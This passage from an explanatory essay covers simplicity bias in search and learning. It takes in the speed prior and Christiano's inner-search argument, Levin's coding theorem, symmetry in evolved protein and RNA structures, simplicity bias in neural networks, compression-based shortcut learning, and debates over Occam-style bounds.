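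The budget has also loosened since 2022, because language models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The number of steps is no longer fixed, and a model can try one approach, reject it and try another. This gives learned search much more room, but it doesn't make training reward short descriptions, so Vendrov's reply to the argument from compression still holds.

### When the simplest program is another search

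A search that does favour short programs can go wrong in a different way if it penalises running time too little. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, imagines looking for a program $M$ with some property $P$ that is quick to check and takes few bits to state, far fewer than $M$ itself. A search for the shortest program with property $P$, if it allows enough running time, will instead return a program that searches for something with property $P$ and then runs it. The short recipe that tests all programs for intelligence works the same way.

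Christiano works out an example in which quadrupling the running time costs one bit. A program of $L$ bits that takes $2^t$ steps then scores $L + t/2$, and lower scores are better. Let $M$ have 1,000 bits and take $2^{2000}$ steps, so that it scores

$$1{,}000 + \frac{2{,}000}{2} = 2{,}000.$$

A search that tries programs in order of length plus the logarithm of running time finds $M$ after about $2^{1000+2000} = 2^{3000}$ steps. If we ignore the few bits needed to write the search, its score is $3{,}000/2 = 1{,}500$. This is 500 bits lower than the score of $M$, so the search counts as the "simplest" answer.

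The speed prior prevents this by charging one bit for each doubling. $M$ then scores 3,000, and the search scores 3,000 plus its own length, so $M$ wins. Every bit that the search leaves out of its description doubles its running time, which costs exactly the bit it saved. For a charge of $\lambda$ bits per doubling and a search that takes $s$ bits to write, the search beats $M$ when

$$\lambda(L + t) + s < L + \lambda t, \quad \text{or} \quad s < (1-\lambda)L.$$

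The running time of $M$ cancels out. With $\lambda = 1/2$, any search shorter than 500 bits beats a 1,000-bit program, and with $\lambda = 1$ no search does.

The same formula suggests that brute-force delegation hardly matters in physically possible searches. With a budget of $2^{300}$ steps, $L + t$ can't exceed 300. If $\lambda = 1/2$, the inner search, including the statement of $P$, would then have to fit in fewer than 150 bits, but Tromp's interpreter alone takes 232 bits in his own language.

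The speed prior doesn't block better search methods, however. Suppose a method of gradual improvement can fill in a 1,000-bit program in $2^{500}$ steps. If the finished program runs quickly, the method scores about 500 under the speed prior, whereas the program written out directly scores at least 1,000. Using the method also changes the tradeoff between length and time. Each bit of the program's length now adds only half a point to the score, but each doubling of its running time still adds a full point, so a doubling of time counts for as much as two bits of length.

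One commenter pointed out that the inner search has to give each candidate much less time than the inner search itself gets. The user could therefore run the inner search and, if it returns yet another search, run that one too. This would work if the user had enough compute to run the inner search and a reliable test. If the test is only approximate, the inner search may find something that passes but differs from the $M$ the user had in mind. Christiano would prefer the outer search to learn directly whatever the inner one would have learned.

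### The coding theorem

Simple results nevertheless have a large and general advantage. If $P(x)$ is the probability that a random program outputs $x$, the coding theorem, which Leonid Levin proved in 1974, gives

$$2^{-K(x)} \le P(x) \le 2^{-K(x) + c},$$

where $c$ doesn't depend on $x$. It assumes a language in which no program is the beginning of another. The lower bound is easy, because $2^{-K(x)}$ is the chance of drawing the shortest program for $x$. The upper bound is more surprising. However many longer programs also produce $x$, together they raise its probability by no more than a constant factor.

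*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a monkey typing at random on a keyboard of $M$ keys. The monkey types a particular string of 1,000 digits with probability $1/M^{1000}$. If a computer runs what the monkey types, a 21-character program can print "01" 500 times, so the chance of getting that string rises to at least $1/M^{21}$.

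The theorem limits the longer programs for each output, but not how many different outputs would pass a test. If a great many complex outputs would pass, selection may still return one of them.

It also applies only to universal computers, which most natural processes are not. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker version for any fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs. Given the rule, one can list all the inputs, work out their outputs and count how often each output appears. A standard code then describes an output of probability $P(x)$ in about $\log_2 1/P(x)$ bits. Common outputs therefore have short descriptions, and complex ones must be rare. In the form that Dingle and colleagues tested,

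$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde{K}(x) - b},$$

where $\tilde{K}$ is an estimate of complexity from a compression program, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each rule.

The rule has to be simple and nonlinear, with many outputs and far more inputs than outputs. It also mustn't produce many strings like the digits of π, which have a short program but look random to compression software. Dingle and colleagues sampled inputs for several such rules and compared them with a random one:

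| Rule | Share of outputs that half the inputs produce | Are the common outputs simple? |
|---|---|---|
| Folding of RNA molecules with 55 bases | Under 0.1% | Yes |
| Equations for a biological clock | 2% | Yes |
| Model of financial trading | 0.6% | Yes |
| Rules for drawing plants | 3% | Yes |
| Multiplication by a random 32 × 32 grid | Under 0.1% | No |

The grid's 1,024 random bits determine which outputs are common. When Dingle and colleagues instead built the grid by shifting a single simple row, the common outputs became simple too.

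The bound is only an upper limit on an output's probability, so a simple output can still be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that outputs with probabilities far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. Few inputs are that simple, which limits the total probability of such outputs. Researchers have since observed the bias toward simple outputs in many other systems, but *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* notes that nobody has yet determined which systems have it.

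### Symmetry in evolved structures

Evolution also appears to be biased toward simplicity. Johnston and colleagues examined 34,287 complexes in which several proteins stick together, and measured each one's complexity by counting the different contact surfaces it needs. The most common arrangements were simple and highly symmetric, much more so than a random sample of possible arrangements would be.

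A simulation tested whether natural selection was responsible by evolving square tiles that stick together into flat shapes. Every shape of 16 tiles had the same, maximum fitness. Only 17 of the 13,079,255 such shapes have the highest symmetry, but they made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the population.

Selection can't explain that preference, because it treated all 16-tile shapes alike. Simple shapes won because many more genomes produce them, so mutation usually supplied one of them first. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports a similar bias in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, a simplified computer model of how bodies develop.

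RNA gives a more direct comparison with nature. Molecules of 30 bases can fold into about three million structures, but only 17,603 of these appear in a database of natural RNA. The structures that random sequences fold into more often also tend to appear more often in the database, with a correlation of 0.71. Johnston and colleagues also drew random values for the 156 parameters of a model of cell division in yeast, and the behaviour of real yeast was both the simplest and the most common result. They expect the bias to be weaker for traits that depend on many genes.

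In the tile simulation, every genome is 384 bits long, whatever shape it builds. A symmetric shape leaves more of those bits free to vary, so evolution can favour simple shapes without favouring short genomes.

### Simplicity bias in neural networks

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis argued in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) that neural networks meet the same conditions. The rule that turns a list of weights into a function is short, because it only has to put the weights into the network and run the network on every input.

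In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether this bias explains why trained networks do well on new data. They used small networks that take seven bits and return one, so there are 128 possible inputs and $2^{128}$ possible functions. They drew weights at random 100 million times to estimate how likely a network is to compute each function before training. They could weaken the bias by drawing the weights from a wider range.

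Then they trained the networks on 64 of the inputs until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. Since $2^{64}$ functions fit the training examples perfectly, choosing one at random does no better on the test than guessing. When the target function was simple, networks with a strong bias made far fewer test errors than networks with a weak one, but both did badly when the target was very complex.

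Even the weak bias made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average one. But the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so each function's probability must fall as $2^{-K}$ to offset that growth. The strongly biased networks came close to that rate, so before training they were about equally likely to produce a function of any complexity. If the probability fell only as $2^{-0.9K}$, functions of complexity 120 would together be 1,024 times as likely as those of complexity 20.

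Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained to recognise images, although they couldn't calculate all the probabilities for these. They also think much of the recent progress in large language models comes from other biases that training adds. Their experiments therefore explain more about why networks generalise at all than about why the best ones generalise so well.

### Why a simplicity bias doesn't select the simplest function

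Mingard's networks learned many different functions from the same 64 examples when trained from 1,000 random starting points. The most common function was usually simpler than the target when the bias was strong, and usually more complex when it was weak. Keinath-Esmail and Louis describe the networks' bias as soft, because it makes simple functions exponentially more likely but doesn't pick out the simplest.

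Suppose the target is the simplest function that fits the 64 training examples, and every function has probability $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its description length in bits. A function that differs from the target on one of the 128 inputs takes about seven more bits to describe, because the description has to specify that input, so it is about 1/128 as likely. There are 128 such functions, so together they are about as likely as the target. Half of them differ on an input outside the training set and so still fit the examples.

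By the same reasoning, functions with two differences together have about a quarter of the target's probability, those with three have about an eighth, and so on. All the rivals combined are about as probable as the target, so even this ideal learner would find the simplest function only about half the time. In a real language, describing an exception takes a few extra bits, which would improve the target's odds.

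Learning can be much harder when the result must be the shortest rule that fits the data. For some classes of rules, including certain Boolean functions, finding that rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every large case.

### Does training minimise program length?

Some recent work connects standard training methods to program length more directly. Engineers commonly train with weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store each weight with a fixed number of digits. If $\delta$ is the smallest size a nonzero weight can have, the lowest total weight of a network that computes a function $f$, measured in units of $\delta$, approaches

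$$\frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

as $K(f)$ grows. Such a network stores its information mainly in which weights are nonzero. Saying where one nonzero weight is in a large grid takes a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the grid's size, so each weight can carry that many bits. By this formula, a function with a million-bit program needs about 50,000 nonzero weights.

With the right amount of weight decay, the best possible network would therefore compress its training data almost as well as the best possible program. But the theorem covers only the best possible setting of the weights, and Musat doesn't claim that training finds it. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) likewise proves that training objectives for transformers, the networks behind language models, can have guarantees like those of Kolmogorov complexity. Even with such an objective, training still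 has to find weights that minimise it.

Musat also looked at random weights, with a less encouraging result. If one draws the weights of ever larger looped networks independently, either almost none of the networks have small weights or almost all of them never output anything. This shows that in some kinds of network, a preference for small weights differs from a preference for short programs. The result is consistent with Mingard's experiments, which used networks without loops. *From SLT to AIT* had left open which architectures, if any, give random weights the same bias as random programs.

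The amount of data also affects how complex a program training selects. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare trained networks with an ideal compressor that minimises

$$\text{bits to describe the model} + N \times \text{extra bits per example},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and the extra bits measure how badly the model predicts. Suppose a rule based on colour takes 100 bits and wastes 0.5 bits per image, while a rule based on shape takes 1,100 bits and wastes 0.1. The colour rule is cheaper overall up to 2,500 images, and the shape rule is cheaper after that.

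Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to classify handwritten digits as above or below 5. In one version, the digits had colours that often indicated the answer. Networks trained on little data relied on colour and switched to shape as the data increased. In another version, the digits had watermarks that revealed the answer once a network had memorised enough of them, and more data made the networks switch from shape to watermarks. Across all the experiments, the predicted and actual switching points correlated at 0.976, although the networks switched gradually and the ideal compressor switches all at once.

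Programs that classify images by colour or watermarks fail on images from other sources. With too little data, the simplest program that passes the test may be a shortcut like these, and with a lot of data, a complex program may exploit quirks of the training set. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends being suspicious of simple solutions to problems that have defeated engineers for decades, because such solutions probably depend on superficial features.

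### Few programs or short programs?

A program that selection returns is not necessarily less trustworthy because a simpler one would also work. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that the learning bound requires fewer examples for short programs because there are few of them, not because they are short. The proof would work equally well for any other small set of programs chosen in advance.

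His example numbers all possible rules and keeps only those whose number is $m^{m^m}$ for some prime $m$ up to $n$, the number of examples. For $n = 1{,}000$ there are 168 such primes. By the learning bound, the chance that any of the 168 rules fits all the examples despite being wrong at least 1% of the time is at most

$$168 \times 0.99^{1000} \approx 0.7\%.$$

If one of the 168 rules fits all the data, we can be over 99% confident that it is right at least 99% of the time. But most of these rules are extremely long. If a rule takes about as many bits as its number, the one for $m = 5$ takes about 7,300 bits, the one for $m = 7$ takes 2.3 million, and the largest takes about $10^{2991}$.

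The mathematics is correct and consistent with the fact that simplicity depends on the language. Someone could invent a language in which each of the 168 rules has an eight-bit name and is therefore short.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that a small set is useful only if it contains a rule that works, and nothing suggests that any of Shalizi's 168 rules would fit 1,000 real examples. A search that starts with the shortest programs and keeps raising the length limit will eventually include the right one, even if nothing is known about it beforehand. A search can't start with the longest program, because there isn't one. This last point is also part of their answer to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, who proposed an "Anti-Occam" method that considers only the most complex hypotheses.

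Their defence is practical. They agree with Shalizi that the bound doesn't show simple hypotheses to be more likely true, and they leave open why the data people care about are so simple. Sterkenburg goes further and argues that learning theory gives a qualified reason to expect simplicity to lead to the truth.

The practical defence doesn't require the shortest program either. An Occam algorithm may return any program that fits the data and has at most $\ell^c m^\alpha$ bits, where $\ell$ is the length of the right program, $m$ is the number of examples, $c$ is at least 1 and $\alpha$ is less than 1. If $\ell = 300$, $c = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/2$, the learning bound requires about 430 million examples for 99% accuracy. With that many examples, the guarantee still holds for a program of up to 6.2 million bits, which is about 20,000 times longer than necessary.

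In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (2005), the philosopher Kevin Kelly finds the textbook justifications for simplicity "wishful, circular, or irrelevant". He defends it instead as a way to minimise how many times an inquirer changes their mind before reaching the truth. Suppose someone is fitting a curve to ever more precise data. If they say "straight line" until the data clearly bend, they may have to change their mind once for each new bend. If they guess a bend too early and the data stay straight, they will have to retreat to the straight line, then return to the curve if a bend appears. In his notes on *Occam's Razor* (2016), Shalizi prefers this defence to nearly all the others, though he isn't yet satisfied with how Kelly's theorems define "complexity" and "faster".
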